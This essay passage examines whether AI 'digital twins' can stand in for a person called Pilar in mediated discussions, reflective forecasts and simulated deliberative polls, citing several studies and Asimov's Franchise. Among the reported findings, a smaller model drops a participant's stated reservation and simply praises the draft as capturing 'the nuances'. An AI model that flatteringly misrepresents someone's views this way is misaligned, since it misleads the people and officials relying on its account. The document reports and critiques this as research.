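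The standard can miss a model's failure to convey a person's reservations. In one of their examples, a participant supported a mandatory wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model kept his reservation. The smaller one only agreed with the draft and added that it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The smaller model could still score well if the mediator would have ignored his reservation anyway, because the outcome might be the same.

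Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator seemed to disregard unusual critiques. In the extreme case, where a procedure ignores whatever Pilar writes, a model could submit gibberish for her without changing anyone's payoffs. Testing more procedures would help, because what she writes might affect the result in at least one of them. But the standard still compares only results, and people also join discussions to put their objections on record, whether or not those objections change the outcome.

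Equal payoffs wouldn't show that Pilar had agreed to send a model, either. If she had, she could read its critique before it went to the mediator, cross out anything she didn't believe, and take her seat back whenever she liked. The model would then be more like an assistant who drafts her letters. Reading the critiques would take up some of the time the model was meant to save, but she could read only those on subjects she cared about. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulating discussions when designing decision procedures, and they don't advocate using them to replace people who are accountable for real decisions.

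### Asking what Pilar would think after reflection

So far the twin has been used to predict Pilar's present answers. Suppose her city is considering a charge for driving in the centre, which she opposes, and officials ask her twin what she would think after a weekend of hearing from experts and other residents. The twin predicts that she would support the charge. Pilar says it is wrong. Her objection would be strong evidence against a prediction of her present view, but the twin predicted that she would disagree now and change her mind later.

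Normalised accuracy doesn't work here either. To score the twin, researchers would need Pilar's view after reflection, which they don't have until she reflects. They would also need to know how often she would reach the same view if she considered the arguments afresh, but they can't repeat the test because she would already have heard the arguments.

The nearest practical test is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a representative group, let its members learn about an issue and discuss it, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that the average opinion often changes substantially, and that people become less polarised on some complex policy questions. Researchers could build a twin of each participant beforehand and seal its prediction of that person's final answer until the poll ended.

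A test of the digital twins would have to compare them with the prediction that nobody changes their mind. If 30 of 100 participants changed their answers, that prediction would be right for 70 of them. Twins that were right for 65 would be less accurate than that prediction, although 65% might look respectable by itself.

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that makes this comparison person by person, and the closest ones are discouraging. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six language models, partly with profiles of real participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The simulated participants failed to reproduce the group's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. They often changed position in simulated discussions, but they did much the same when they couldn't see one another's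 arguments. Restating their starting positions sharply reduced the changes. So if Pilar's twin changes its answer during a simulated debate, the change may have little to do with the debate.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave people and simulated partisans the same balanced information. The people became less hostile to the opposing party, but the partisans that GPT-5.1 simulated became more hostile. The simulated partisans were generic Republicans and Democrats, so the result doesn't measure how well a detailed twin of Pilar would do. But it shows that a model can predict a change in the wrong direction, which a test of people's present opinions wouldn't reveal.

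Better models may pass such tests, and a good record would give Pilar a reason to take her twin's forecast seriously. But the record would cover only a few days of discussion, so nobody could use it to check what she would think after three hundred years in a simulation like Marta's. Even for the driving charge, a correct forecast would depend on which experts the organisers chose, because Pilar might accept one panel's conclusions and reject another's.

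*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests a more modest use for simulated discussions, which could bring out arguments and perspectives without standing in for a real public. The city could show Pilar the argument that supposedly changes her twin's mind, perhaps that the charge would pay for more buses. She could judge it for herself, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

### A compass for the public

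A city might want to combine thousands of such answers into one verdict. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss systems that collect people's opinions and produce statements of what the public thinks. They argue that these statements should help people govern themselves but not bind them. They compare a good statement to a compass, which shows possible directions without prescribing a route.

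Their main reason is that the collective will is indeterminate. Different methods produce different pictures of it, and no independent fact about what the public wants could show that one of them is uniquely correct. Some pictures can still be better than others. A picture should change when what people want really changes, and people should be able to recognise themselves in it. They should also have a chance to reflect on their views among others who disagree. But a more accurate model can't remove the need to choose a method, just as better arithmetic couldn't settle which voting rule Greenie's ideal selves should use.

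Revel and Pénigaud apply the same caution to deliberative polls. Even a well-run poll describes a hypothetical public that has had more time and information than the actual one. A simulated poll is a step further from the actual public because its participants are hypothetical too.

Indeterminacy can't be the whole reason, though, because elections also approximate what the public wants imperfectly, and their results still bind people. In an election, citizens cast the votes themselves, can find out how officials counted them, and can vote differently next time. If a city asked residents to approve a simulated poll in a referendum, published how the poll worked and let them repeal the result, the poll's verdict would have a much better claim to bind them, mostly because of the referendum.

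Revel and Pénigaud recall *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer called Multivac has replaced elections. Multivac has absorbed everything humanity has produced, and it briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" before deciding who will govern. If Pilar's city relied on twins, it would go further, because it could announce her verdict on the driving charge without interviewing anyone.
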